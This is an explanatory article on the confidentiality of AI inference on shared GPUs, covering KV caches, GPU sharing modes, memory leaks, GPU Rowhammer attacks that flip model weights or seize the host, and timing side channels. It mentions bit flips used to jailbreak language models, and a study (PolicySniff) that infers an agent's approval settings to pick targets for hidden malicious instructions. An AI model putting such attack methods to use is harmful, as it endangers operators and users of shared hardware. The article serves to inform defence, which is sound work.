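# Confidentiality of AI inference on shared accelerators

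## What is held in an AI accelerator during inference, and who else can reach it?

Inference means running a trained AI model on new input (the prompt), such as a question or a document, to produce an answer. The prompt and the answer may need protection during inference, and so may the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A developer can spend millions of dollars producing the weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Encryption protects all of this data on a network or a disk, but usually not during computation, because ordinary arithmetic needs unencrypted values. Those values sit in the memory of an accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), and security researchers have mostly studied NVIDIA's.

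*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a proposal for hiding weights in GPU memory, describes the usual arrangement, in which the model company rents accelerators in a cloud company's data centre and controls the software on them, while the cloud company owns the servers and the wiring between them. Other customers may share the same equipment. Customers who share equipment are called tenants, and they have no practical way to inspect their neighbours.

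### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator, such as a GPU, sits in a server next to an ordinary processor, the CPU, which has its own memory and runs the operating system. The CPU side is called the host. A GPU does arithmetic in many identical compute units; the H100, a widely used NVIDIA data-centre chip, has 132. *Behind Bars*, a security study of the H100 by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes the chip's memory. Each compute unit has a small private cache, which is fast memory for data in current use. All the units share a larger second cache, the L2, which sits between them and the on-board memory. The H100 in the study had 50 MB of L2 cache and 80 GB of on-board memory.

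Data-centre chips use HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stacked next to the processor. Workstation cards mostly use GDDR, a cheaper kind originally made for graphics cards. The host reaches either kind over a connection inside the server, commonly the PCIe bus. GPUs in the same machine or rack may have faster links to each other, such as NVIDIA's NVLink.

The CPU sends work to the GPU by launching kernels, functions that the GPU runs on many compute units at once. A single answer takes a great many launches. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a 40-layer model in which one streamlined type of layer uses 15 kernels when the model reads a prompt and 11 when it writes a token.

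### One request, from the user's device and back

According to Jain and colleagues, the serving software copies the weights from host memory to HBM when the service starts, and they stay there unchanged for as long as it runs. Millions of requests may use the same copy.

The following path through vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine, comes from Gordic's *Inside vLLM*. Companies with closed models run their own engines, and details will differ.

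1. The user's device encrypts the prompt and sends it to the service, which decrypts it. From here the text is in ordinary host memory.
2. The CPU splits the text into tokens, which are word fragments with a number each, and puts the request in a queue. Host memory now has both the text and the token numbers.
3. When the request's turn comes, the engine reserves blocks of GPU memory for it and copies the token numbers to the GPU.
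4. Prefill begins: the model reads the prompt, in one pass or, if it is long, in several. Each layer computes activations, the intermediate values for this particular input. They move through the compute units, the caches and HBM, and most give way to the next layer's within moments. Some do not. For every token, each attention layer also computes a "key" and a "value", lists of numbers through which later tokens can refer back to it, and the engine stores these in HBM. This store is the KV cache.
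5. From the last position in the prompt the model computes a score for each possible next token, and the engine picks one. That is the first token of the answer.
6. Decode begins: the model runs again on the newest token alone, reading the weights and the whole KV cache of the conversation, adding a key and a value per layer, and producing one more token. This repeats until the answer is complete.
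7. The engine turns the tokens back into text in host memory, and the service encrypts the text and sends it to the user, often piece by piece.

The KV cache therefore also holds keys and values for the answer, because the model computes them for each generated token it reads back during decode.

Gordic explains that when a request finishes, vLLM returns its memory blocks to a pool of free blocks without wiping them, so their contents are still usable. If a later request opens with the same text, vLLM reuses those blocks instead of recomputing them. This is called prefix caching, and vLLM has it on by default. A block stays available for reuse until the engine is about to assign it to something else.

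### The size of the KV cache, and where it travels

For a standard model the size follows from the architecture:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 is there because each token has keys and values. A KV head is one of the parallel sets of them that a layer keeps, and the head dimension is the length of each list. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, works the sum for Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024 with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per value:

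2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

A conversation of 8,000 tokens then occupies about 2.6 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens about 42 GB. The weights take 140 GB, so this model needs more than one 80 GB chip for the weights alone.

Newer designs need much less. *Minima-KV*, a 2026 paper on compressing the cache, gives 65,536 bytes per token for Qwen3.6-27B, in which only 16 of 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the conversation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's main cache takes 890 bytes per token, or roughly 7 MB for the same 8,000 tokens. It also has a fixed-size store for the most recent tokens.

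A small cache leaves less data to protect, but it is also easier to keep and move, and operators do both. DeepSeek-AI keeps a persistent copy of the cache on solid-state drives or in host memory. Its earlier report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also describes on-disk storage for prompts that begin the same way. vLLM's published design for overflow (2026) moves cached data from the accelerator to host memory, and from there to a file system, object storage or other machines.

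Large services also tend to run prefill and decode on different machines, because prefill is limited by arithmetic and decode by memory speed. Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University's *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) calls this split the standard architecture for large-scale serving. With this split, every request's KV cache crosses a network. For one older-style model, the paper reports about 60 gigabits per second of cache from a single eight-GPU instance processing 32,000-token prompts, which is why the two groups of machines are normally in the same data centre. Newer models produce roughly a tenth as much, and the paper proposes sending their cache between data centres over ordinary Ethernet.

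How long a cache survives depends on the service. According to OpenAI's documentation, caches for GPT-5.6 and later models last at least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours for customers who pay for it, and OpenAI may keep them longer. The documentation also says that the cache may be stored encrypted in GPU-local storage, and that it contains key and value tensors (arrays of numbers) but not the tokens themselves. Leaving out the tokens protects confidentiality less than it might seem to, because the tensors are computed from them. On Azure, Microsoft usually clears in-memory caches after 5 to 10 minutes without use, but an extended option moves them to GPU-local storage for up to 24 hours.

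### Ways of sharing the hardware

| Form of sharing | What each user gets | What users still have in common | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | The whole GPU, in turns | Compute units, caches and on-board memory | Development, testing, work that comes in bursts |
| Parallel processes (NVIDIA's MPS) | Some of the compute units, alongside others | L2 cache, memory capacity and bandwidth | Batch jobs, closely coupled programs |
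| MIG partitions | Dedicated compute units, L2 cache and memory | Power budget, PCIe bus, sometimes the driver | Small and medium models in production |
| Virtual GPU | A virtual machine with its own driver and a share of the card | The physical card | Remote workstations, rendering, smaller inference jobs |
| Several GPUs in one server | One or more whole GPUs | The server and some of its connections | Larger rented jobs |
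| Batching | Answers from one running model | The GPU, the engine and the weights | Large model services |

NVIDIA chips use time slicing by default. Each program runs in a context, the GPU's counterpart to a CPU process, and a scheduler gives the contexts the chip in turn. Kernels from different programs never run at the same time under this scheme, though data copies may overlap with them (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*).

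Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run at the same time. On GPUs from the Volta generation onward, it separates the programs' memory, but they still share the L2 cache and memory bandwidth, and a fatal fault in one program terminates the others that are running. Schieffer and colleagues consider it unsuitable for sharing between different users for that reason. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of the field, adds the commercial objection that programs competing for the cache cause unpredictable delays.

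MIG (Multi-Instance GPU) divides the hardware itself. NVIDIA advertises up to seven instances per chip, each with its own compute, memory and cache. On the 96 GB H100 that Schieffer and colleagues tested, the smallest instance had 16 compute units and 11 GB of usable memory. Seven of these instances leave 15% of the compute units idle, and an operator cannot change the partitions while programs are running. The instances are also not completely isolated. Schieffer and colleagues saw them slow each other down because they share the chip's power limit, and timing experiments have found signals that cross the partitions. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) note in *PAGE404* that tenants who receive their partitions in containers, a light form of separation on one operating system, all depend on the same GPU driver. With virtual GPUs, each user has a separate guest driver.

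Batching is a different kind of sharing, because the users are customers of one model and never run code on the chip. Singh calculates that an H100 decoding for one user at a time uses about 1/295 of its arithmetic capacity, since it spends nearly all its time fetching weights from memory. Batching uses the chip more efficiently because one fetch serves many requests. In vLLM, as Gordic describes it, the engine joins all the users' tokens into one long sequence, and masks inside the attention computation restrict each user's tokens to that user's own conversation. Each conversation has its own KV cache, apart from any reused prefixes. The engine's software therefore keeps the customers in a batch separate, with no hardware partition between them.

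Public evidence on who uses which form of sharing is indirect but fairly consistent. Large models fill whole GPUs. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running one model across 12 servers with eight H100s each. *Flex-MIG* (2025), which presents a more flexible way to use MIG, excludes large language models because they already saturate a GPU or need several. A user of a big commercial chatbot therefore most likely shares the chip with other users of the same chatbot.

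Cloud providers offer fractions of a GPU for smaller jobs. AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025) announces instances with as little as an eighth of a GPU and 3 GB of memory, for remote workstations, machine-learning research and game streaming. Google Cloud offers halves, quarters and eighths. Lohmeyer (2026), in *Google Cloud and NVIDIA expand AI innovation across industries at GTC 2026*, recommends the half for running language models and the eighth for remote desktops. In its advice for its Kubernetes service, which runs customers' containers, Microsoft describes one whole GPU per workload as the traditional arrangement. For customers who want to share GPUs, it recommends MIG in production and time slicing mostly for experiments.

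These customers may be teams within one company sharing a GPU, in which case a leak between partitions matters much less.

### Four observers

The danger from another tenant depends on whether it runs its programs on the same GPU as the victim, in the same server or only on the same network. It has no administrator rights on the victim's machine, and can at most notice effects on its own speed unless the separation between tenants fails, in which case it may reach memory directly. Jain and colleagues also consider a tenant whose GPU shares NVLink connections with the victim's. How often this occurs is disputed. Nazaraliyev and colleagues report that NVIDIA, in response to their findings, said untrusted tenants do not share NVLink.

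Another user of the same service can see much less: the answers to their own requests, how long those take, and the bill. Prefix caching can still reveal something about other users' prompts. OpenAI warns in its documentation of cache-hit probing, in which someone submits guesses at a prompt and looks for signs that the service has processed the same text before. It suggests that businesses give each customer a separate cache key. Microsoft does not share prompt caches between Azure subscriptions.

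The host operator is the company that runs the machines, together with anyone who has taken over its administrative tools. A model company that owns its data centre is also the host operator. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for protected AI services, assumes an opponent who controls the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that creates and manages virtual machines. On an unprotected server, such an opponent can read the host's memory, including prompts and answers. Jain and colleagues instead trust the operating system, the drivers and the virtual machine that the cloud company provides, and treat the surrounding hardware and neighbours as the threat. Their defence would do nothing against the opponent in *EnclaveX*, so a claim that a system is secure means little until the reader knows which opponent its designers assumed.

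Someone with physical access, such as a technician, an intruder or a person who handled the equipment before delivery, can open the server. Jain and colleagues give the example of a device on the PCIe bus that records traffic between host and GPU. An interposer between a processor and its memory can both observe and alter the traffic. File permissions and partitions do not prevent this, because the observer works at a level below the software that enforces them.

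### Leaks and protections: the basic terms

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or power use, that reveals something about secret data. For example, if a neighbour's program slows down whenever a model starts on a new prompt, those slowdowns are a side channel, even though the victim has done nothing wrong. In a covert channel, two cooperating programs use a hidden path of this kind to pass data across a boundary meant to separate them. Covert channels often carry more data than side channels because the sender is transmitting deliberately. A high covert-channel speed therefore shows that a boundary leaks, but not that an unwilling victim would lose data at that rate.

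A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine enclosed in a TEE on the CPU. Confidential computing uses TEEs to protect data during processing. On recent NVIDIA chips it extends to the GPU, where it controls access to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but leaves the contents unencrypted.

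The user of a remote machine cannot see whether these protections are switched on, so the hardware supplies attestation, a signed statement of what it is and what software it is running. Most users have no such statement to check. Jain and colleagues write, without giving a count, that most inference runs without confidential computing because of the delay it adds.

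## Can one user read or alter another user's data in GPU memory?

Address translation keeps tenants' data separate in GPU memory. Each program uses its own virtual addresses, which the GPU converts to physical locations using page tables that the driver writes and stores in GPU memory. A program normally has no page-table entry for another tenant's data, so it has no address through which to read or alter that data.

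This separation fails if a new program receives memory that still holds the previous program's data, if an attacker gets around the software that sets the boundaries, or if the page tables change. Researchers have found examples of all three. The most serious hardware attacks worked on workstation cards with GDDR6 memory but failed on the few HBM chips that researchers tried.

### Data left behind

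Besides its cache, each compute unit has a small, fast store called local memory, which programs manage directly. A kernel copies the data it is working on into local memory, and on some GPUs the data remains there after the kernel ends. *LeftoverLocals*, a January 2024 disclosure by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how another user's kernel could then read that data, even from a separate container.

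Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the local memory leak on chips from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google confirmed it on some of Imagination's mobile GPUs. The tests did not find the leak on devices from NVIDIA, Arm or Intel, and NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected. Academic studies had found that older NVIDIA GPUs leaked local memory, and Trail of Bits suggests that NVIDIA may have fixed the problem because of those studies.

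The demonstration used an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop card, and an open model with 7 billion parameters. The attacker was another user of the same machine who could run GPU programs but had no special rights. Each GPU call leaked about 5.5 MB. The model has about 33 layers, so one query leaked about 181 MB, roughly half of it weights and half layer inputs.

For most layers, the leaked data is only a fragment of the weights and inputs, because these can run to hundreds of megabytes. But the last layer's input is about 4 KB, small enough to fit entirely in local memory, and together with the layer's weights it determines the next token of the answer. The leaked weights were enough to identify which public model the victim was running, so the attacker could download the rest. The researchers recovered the victim's chat answers, except for a few tokens that were repeated, missing or wrong.

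The attack depended partly on the set-up. The researchers replaced one of the serving program's multiplication routines with a more conventional one that made the leak easier to exploit, although they say a more complex attack would work without the change. They also relied on the victim using a public model. With private weights, the attacker would have had the last layer's input but no easy way to turn it into text.

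By the time of the disclosure, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, Qualcomm had new firmware for some devices, and Imagination had released a fix to its customers. AMD was still considering what to do, and a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked data. Developers can also protect a program's data by overwriting local memory with zeros before each kernel ends, but the compiler may remove these writes as useless, and users can rarely inspect the compiled code.

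The finished conversations that vLLM leaves unwiped in its KV cache are a similar case. Other programs cannot normally reach them, so their confidentiality depends on the boundary around the engine.

### Flaws in the software between tenants

Many cloud services run customers' programs in containers. NVIDIA's container toolkit gives a container access to the GPU. It does part of this work on the host, outside the container, so a flaw in the toolkit can let a malicious container escape onto the host. Two such flaws are CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266. NVIDIA has released fixes for both, but hosts without them remain vulnerable. The security company Eclypsium points out that GPU workloads introduced ways to escape a container that did not exist on CPU-only systems.

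An escape like this bypasses the GPU's memory protection, and an attacker who can read the text in host memory doesn't need to decode anything from the GPU.

Renting a whole server does not remove the problem either, because the server had earlier tenants. In 2019 Eclypsium described a group of attacks it called Cloudborne, which planted code in a server's management controller. This is a small separate computer that operators use to run the machine remotely. The planted code survived reinstallation of the operating system and could remain when the server passed to the next customer.

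### How Rowhammer changes data

GPU memory is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and their charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every row many times a second. Rapid access to one row makes the neighbouring rows leak faster, and a cell that loses too much charge before its next refresh changes its value. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter data that it has no permission to write, because the program accesses only its own rows.

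Memory makers have added a defence called target row refresh. The chip detects rows that are accessed unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers evade the defence by also accessing decoy rows.

Rowhammer attacks on ordinary computer memory have been publicly known for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first attack to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. Three stronger attacks followed in spring 2026: *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues, 2026), *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026). *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a much more powerful attack, followed in August. *GPUHammer*, *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor* all came from the University of Toronto.

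All five attacks require the attacker to run programs on the GPU. Someone who only sends prompts to a chatbot cannot do this, so the attacks apply to rented or shared GPUs and to machines that run untrusted code.

| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Flips per GB | ECC | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Off | Damage to AI models |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | 758 | Off | Control of the host, if its IOMMU is off |
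| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 on the A6000 | Off | Control of the host, if its IOMMU is off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Off | Control of the host, even with the IOMMU on |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,768 to 377,552 | Off for these counts; on in further A6000 tests | Control of the host with ECC on |

The host's IOMMU limits which parts of host memory a device can reach. The rates come from the comparison in *GPUThor* and don't show the large differences between individual cards. When Hu and colleagues tried a faster version of their attack on 16 vulnerable A6000s, they found from 233 to 4,051 flips per GB. In *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, Schneier quotes totals for GeForge of 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and 202 on the A6000.

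### Damaged and altered models

In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues found only eight bit flips in the four memory banks they tested, but a single flip in any of five image-recognition models cut its accuracy by 56 to 80%. Models often store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which use five bits for the exponent. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, which is large enough to swamp the other values in the calculation.

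In GPUHammer, the attacker and the victim shared the GPU by time slicing. The attacker had to find weak cells in its own memory and then get the victim's data placed there. The attack could not read any data, so it threatened the integrity of the answers, not their confidentiality.

A model's owner can detect changed weights by comparing them with a clean copy. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues instead changed one instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of basic mathematical routines. This left the weights intact, so the comparison would have found nothing. The accuracy of the same five models fell from between 57 and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%.

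A language model may still answer fluently after someone has tampered with it. In *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (CNN, 29 October), Lyngaas (2026) reported on new research showing that an attack on the hardware that runs major AI models can make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers. Such answers could be worse than a collapse in accuracy, which an operator would probably notice within minutes. *GPUBreach* cites earlier work that used bit flips to jailbreak language models, or make them ignore their safety training.

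### From flipped bits to stolen data

The page tables are stored in GPU memory. If a bit flip changes the physical address in one of their entries, the program that uses the entry gets access to a different piece of memory. The spring 2026 attacks directed such a flip so that an ordinary program gained control of its own page tables. The program could then write any entry and read or change anything on the card.

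Lin and colleagues used this in *GPUBreach* to steal encryption keys from another program taking turns on the same GPU. The program was part of cuPQC, an NVIDIA library for encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and each key was in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. The attack recovered the full private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The researchers also copied weights from a running language model.

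The demonstrations did not include reading other people's prompts, but the same access could expose them, because activations and KV caches are in the same memory. Cached conversations stay there for minutes or longer, so an attacker would have far more time to find them than to find those keys.

*GPUBreach* lists time slicing and MPS among the settings where the attack applies. The attack does not apply where several virtual GPUs take turns on a card, because NVIDIA disables a memory feature there that the attack needs. Lin and colleagues say it is unknown whether the attack applies under MIG or confidential computing on the GPU. MIG is found mainly on data-centre chips with HBM, where they had no bit flips to work with.

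### From the GPU to the whole machine

A GPU can read and write host memory as well as its own, since it has to exchange data with the CPU. An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can therefore point them at host memory. An ordinary program using GDDRHammer gained access to all of the host's memory in 63 seconds on average. Wan and colleagues showed the same kind of access with GeForge.

Both attacks work only when the IOMMU is off. When it is on, the GPU can reach only the host memory that the driver has set aside for it. NVIDIA and AMD recommend switching it on, but *GPUThor* notes that it is commonly off by default in Ubuntu Linux.

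GPUBreach got past the IOMMU through flaws in NVIDIA's driver. The driver runs on the CPU with full privileges and reads messages that the GPU leaves in the areas of memory the IOMMU lets it access. In dozens of places, the driver used values from those messages without checking them, apparently because only trusted parts of the GPU were supposed to write there. An attacker who controlled the GPU could supply false values to corrupt the driver, and so take over the operating system. The researchers confirmed the flaws across a wide range of driver versions, although the full attack also relied on side channels to locate data in the operating system's memory.

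Control of the host is the worst of these results for confidentiality because it gives a tenant the powers of the host operator. It also matters on a single-user machine, where a downloaded program with permission to use the GPU could take over the rest of the system.

Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. The paper proposes that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted. The driver would copy each message to a private buffer and check its sizes and positions against fixed limits before using it. This would protect the host but not the other tenants' data on the GPU.

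### Why error correction can fail

For a year, the standard defense against these attacks was ECC, an error-correcting code. In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA wrote that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem", in a notice quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). ECC stopped the first four attacks, but on GDDR6 cards it takes 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, and some operators leave it off. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud companies offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

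The ECC on these cards can correct one flipped bit in a block of data and detect two. Storing four copies of each bit has the same effect and is easier to understand. A 0 is stored as 0000 and a 1 as 1111, and any other pattern is an error.

- After one flip, 0000 might become 0001. The nearest valid pattern is 0000, so the circuit restores it correctly.
- After two flips, it might become 0011, which is equally far from 0000 and 1111. The circuit cannot tell which was right, and reports an error that it cannot correct.
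- After three flips, it might become 0111. The nearest valid pattern is now 1111. The circuit "corrects" the last 0 to a 1 and records a routine repair, and the program receives a 1 where it had stored a 0.

Storing four copies would waste a lot of memory. NVIDIA has not published its own code, but Lin and colleagues infer from their *GPUThor* tests that it adds one byte of check data to every 16 bytes. As in the example, three flips within those 16 bytes can leave the block one flip away from a wrong but valid pattern. The researchers observed this on an A6000 with ECC on. Three bits flipped, the circuit flipped a fourth while trying to repair them, and the GPU counted the event as a corrected error.

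Three flips so close together are very unlikely when flips are rare, but GPUThor causes enough flips to find some. Earlier attacks used as many accesses on decoys as on the rows that cause flips, whereas GPUThor concentrates on the rows that cause flips and still evades the memory's defence. Its highest flip rate, on the A5000, is almost 500 times GDDRHammer's and not far below the 550,000 flips per GB that a leading attack reached on ordinary computer memory. With ECC off, tests on all four cards found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. Most of the double flips and both triple flips were on the A5000.

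The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned, because the other three cards were in a cloud that did not offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that the attack took over the host with ECC on for all four cards, but the paper shows this only for the A6000.

On that card, the tests with ECC on produced 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, and the one silent error described above. The silent error was enough to take full control of the host with the IOMMU on. Some of the detected errors could also be exploited, because programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds after the GPU detected an error. On a host with the IOMMU off, this was long enough to take over the machine. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in places suitable for this attack.

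This is still a demanding attack. Finding usable errors without setting off the GPU's safeguards took about four days on the card tested, although the final stage took under two minutes. With ECC off, the whole attack took about a minute on each of the four models. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had the GPU to itself, so they have shown that a malicious program can take over its host despite ECC, but not yet that it can steal another user's data on a busy shared card.

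Causing a crash is much easier. On these cards, each detected error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU, and GPUThor caused about one such error an hour on the A6000. Lin and colleagues estimate that repeated attacks could keep a cloud machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. The card has a limited number of spare memory rows to replace faulty ones. Within 18 hours of testing, it had used up the spare rows in one bank and met NVIDIA's conditions for a warranty replacement.

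### Which chips are affected

All the bit flips in these five papers occurred in GDDR6 memory on NVIDIA cards from the 2020 Ampere generation. Hu and colleagues tested eight workstation cards from the next generation, Ada, and found no flips. GPUThor also failed on Ada cards, including the L4, which AWS uses in its fractional instances. It failed on some Ampere cards with GDDR6 as well, including the A10.

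The largest AI models typically run on GPUs with HBM, so for them the important question is whether these attacks can flip bits in HBM. GPUHammer flipped no bits on an A100, an Ampere data-centre chip with HBM2e. GPUThor, which is thousands of times more productive, flipped none on an A30 with HBM2. The A30 result is stronger evidence that HBM resists such attacks, but it covers only one older GPU, and the researchers had designed GPUThor around the defences in GDDR6.

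HBM may not be immune. According to *GPUHammer*, laboratory tests with special equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 accesses. The A6000s that Hu and colleagues measured typically needed about 11,000, so HBM2 seems to have the same weakness but be more resistant. Lin and colleagues say that the cards that withstood GPUThor may have different defences that a more sophisticated attack could defeat, or may not be vulnerable at all. According to *GPUBreach*'s summary, NVIDIA's own notice indicates that several generations may be affected, including Hopper, the H100's generation.

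Newer chips have more protection. From the A100 onward, data-centre GPUs can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, so other tenants' programs keep running. HBM3 and GDDR7 also have an additional error-correcting code inside the memory chips. Neither feature fully protects against three bit flips in one block, because confinement depends on detecting the error, and attacks on recent CPU memory have already overcome error correction inside the chips.

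### What operators can do

NVIDIA issued new guidance in August 2026 as Security Notice 5873. OSG (2026), a network for scientific computing, told its members that there was no CVE number because Rowhammer is a weakness of DRAM in general. According to The Hacker News, the GPUThor researchers recommend that operators avoid sharing a GPU between tenants, restrict untrusted GPU programs, and monitor error counts.

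ECC is worth having on despite GPUThor. It stops the four earlier attacks, lengthens this one from about a minute to days, and leaves evidence. An operator can use that evidence as follows:

1. Switch ECC on and record the normal number of corrected errors for each card.
2. Read the counter regularly, and look for a sudden rise or for newly replaced rows.
3. If either appears, find out which customer's programs were running, and move other customers off the card.

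Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising. A silent three-bit error, the most dangerous case, does not cause the GPU to replace a row, so the second signal can miss it.

Driver updates could do more to protect cards already in use. If the driver kept page tables in a region separate from memory that customers control, an attacker would find it much harder to target them with a bit flip. *GPUBreach* suggests both this and placing the tables at random locations. Another proposal is to store a cryptographic check value with each page-table entry. The GPU would recompute the value whenever it used the entry and reject the entry if the two values did not match, however many bits had flipped.

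Fixing the underlying fault requires new memory or new memory controllers. One design, per-row activation counting, counts every access to each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before there are enough accesses to flip their bits, so decoys no longer help the attacker. Stronger error-correcting codes could correct more flips, but would take more memory and bandwidth.

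## What can a neighbour on the same machine learn from timing?

In a timing attack, the attacker only measures how long their own program's work takes, so the separation between tenants stays intact, whereas Rowhammer breaks it. When two programs need the same part of a machine at the same moment, one has to wait. An attacker who repeatedly times a small task, such as reading their own program's memory, can therefore tell when a neighbour is busy and for how long.

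The delays follow the pattern of the victim's work, though they contain none of its data. Each model runs its own sequence of long and short kernels, so a record of the delays can identify the model. Prefill runs a few long kernels and decode runs many short ones, so an attacker who knows the model can work out the length of an answer from how long decode lasts. The lengths of the prompt and answer may suggest the task, since a long prompt with a short answer is often a request for a summary. Recovering words requires a signal that differs from one token to the next, and the best evidence for such a signal comes from the host's CPU.

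In most of these attacks, the attacker first runs a set of candidate models, records the delays each one causes, and trains a classifier on those records. The attacker then records the delays the victim causes and uses the classifier to find the closest match. The classifier can only identify models it was trained on, and it does worse if the victim's machine behaves differently from the one used for training. Researchers mostly report an F1 score, which combines how often the classifier is right when it names a model with what share of that model's runs it identifies. Random guessing among 20 equally common candidates would score about 5%.

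In 2018 Naghibijouybari and colleagues used one program to spy on others on the same GPU, recovering keystrokes, identifying websites and counting the neurons in a small neural network. They relied largely on performance counters, which are built-in tallies of hardware activity meant for programmers. NVIDIA then restricted the counters to privileged users, but another group bypassed the restriction by installing an older driver in a virtual machine, as Kim, Lim and colleagues recount in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*. Most of the recent attacks on GPUs don't use the counters and need only a clock.

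### Taking turns on one GPU

Kim and colleagues presented an attack in August 2026 that works under time slicing. The attacker times a trivial task that is still unfinished when the attacker's turn ends, so the measurement includes the neighbour's turn, whose length varies with the work the neighbour has to do. The attack does not require the two programs to compete for a cache or for memory.

On three consumer cards, the attack identified which of 20 image-recognition networks the victim was training, with an average F1 score of 94.40%. It did almost as well when the victim trained on pictures the attacker had never used. It also correctly identified, about 92% of the time, which of 200 websites a Chrome browser was displaying, and MPS gave no protection.

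Those results came from machines running little else. When Kim and colleagues ran one to three extra programs on the GPU, the average score for the networks fell to 73.74%. The score was about 86% when the attacker had trained its classifier with the same number of extra programs running, and about 50% in the worst case where the numbers differed.

In November, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) applied the same technique to language models in *PolicySniff*. They targeted an agent, a model that can use tools such as email or a file system. An operator can use the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every request, to instruct an agent either to ask a person before doing anything consequential or to go ahead without asking. An attacker who plans to hide malicious instructions in a document would want to find agents that don't ask.

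The setting affects timing by changing which parts of the model run. The study used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, many layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The choice depends on all the earlier text, including a system prompt that is already in the KV cache. The serving software ran each chosen expert separately, so the time taken depended on which experts were chosen. In one experiment, requests under the stricter setting finished about 80 milliseconds sooner.

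In the main test, the attacker identified which of two settings was active with 94.17% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.82% on tasks where both settings led to the same decision, so the timing revealed information that the agent's behaviour did not.

The test conditions favoured the attacker, however. It knew the wording of both settings, the exact task and the order of the requests, and it had profiled both settings on the same GPU. Requests arrived one at a time, and no third tenant was active. The attack was also conspicuous because it raised the victim's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. With gentler probing, the response time was 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5%.

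Operators have several possible defences:

- **Restrict precise timing functions.** Kim and colleagues expect this to stop the present attack, but a later one could use another clock.
- **Give every program turns of equal length.** This removes the signal. The likely cost is idle time whenever a program has too little work to fill its turn.
- **Use serving software that combines the experts' work.** Fu and colleagues found that vLLM's combined version ran the same 216 kernels in every one of 360 decode steps. They did not check prefill, the phase they had attacked.
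- **Take the approval rule out of the prompt.** A separate program can check each action after the model has proposed it. In a test this cut the attacker's accuracy from 95.83% to 47.37% on the cases it could classify. But the checking program had received a trusted label for every action, and an agent with open-ended tasks would have no such labels.

### Virtual GPUs

Tenants with virtual GPUs also take turns on one chip, and some of the chip's internal state survives from one turn to the next. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang used the translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), which store recent conversions from virtual to physical addresses so that the GPU doesn't have to look them up again. The victim's work pushes out some of the attacker's entries, so the attacker's next reads that need those entries take longer.

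The study used the A10, a card that Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent rent out in fractions. The attacker needed only an ordinary virtual machine on the same card as the victim. From there, the attacker could identify which of 100 websites the victim had opened on a virtual desktop 91% of the time, although the rate was only 45% for two of the sites. In the game Counter-Strike 2, the attacker could tell whether an opponent was hiding behind an obstacle.

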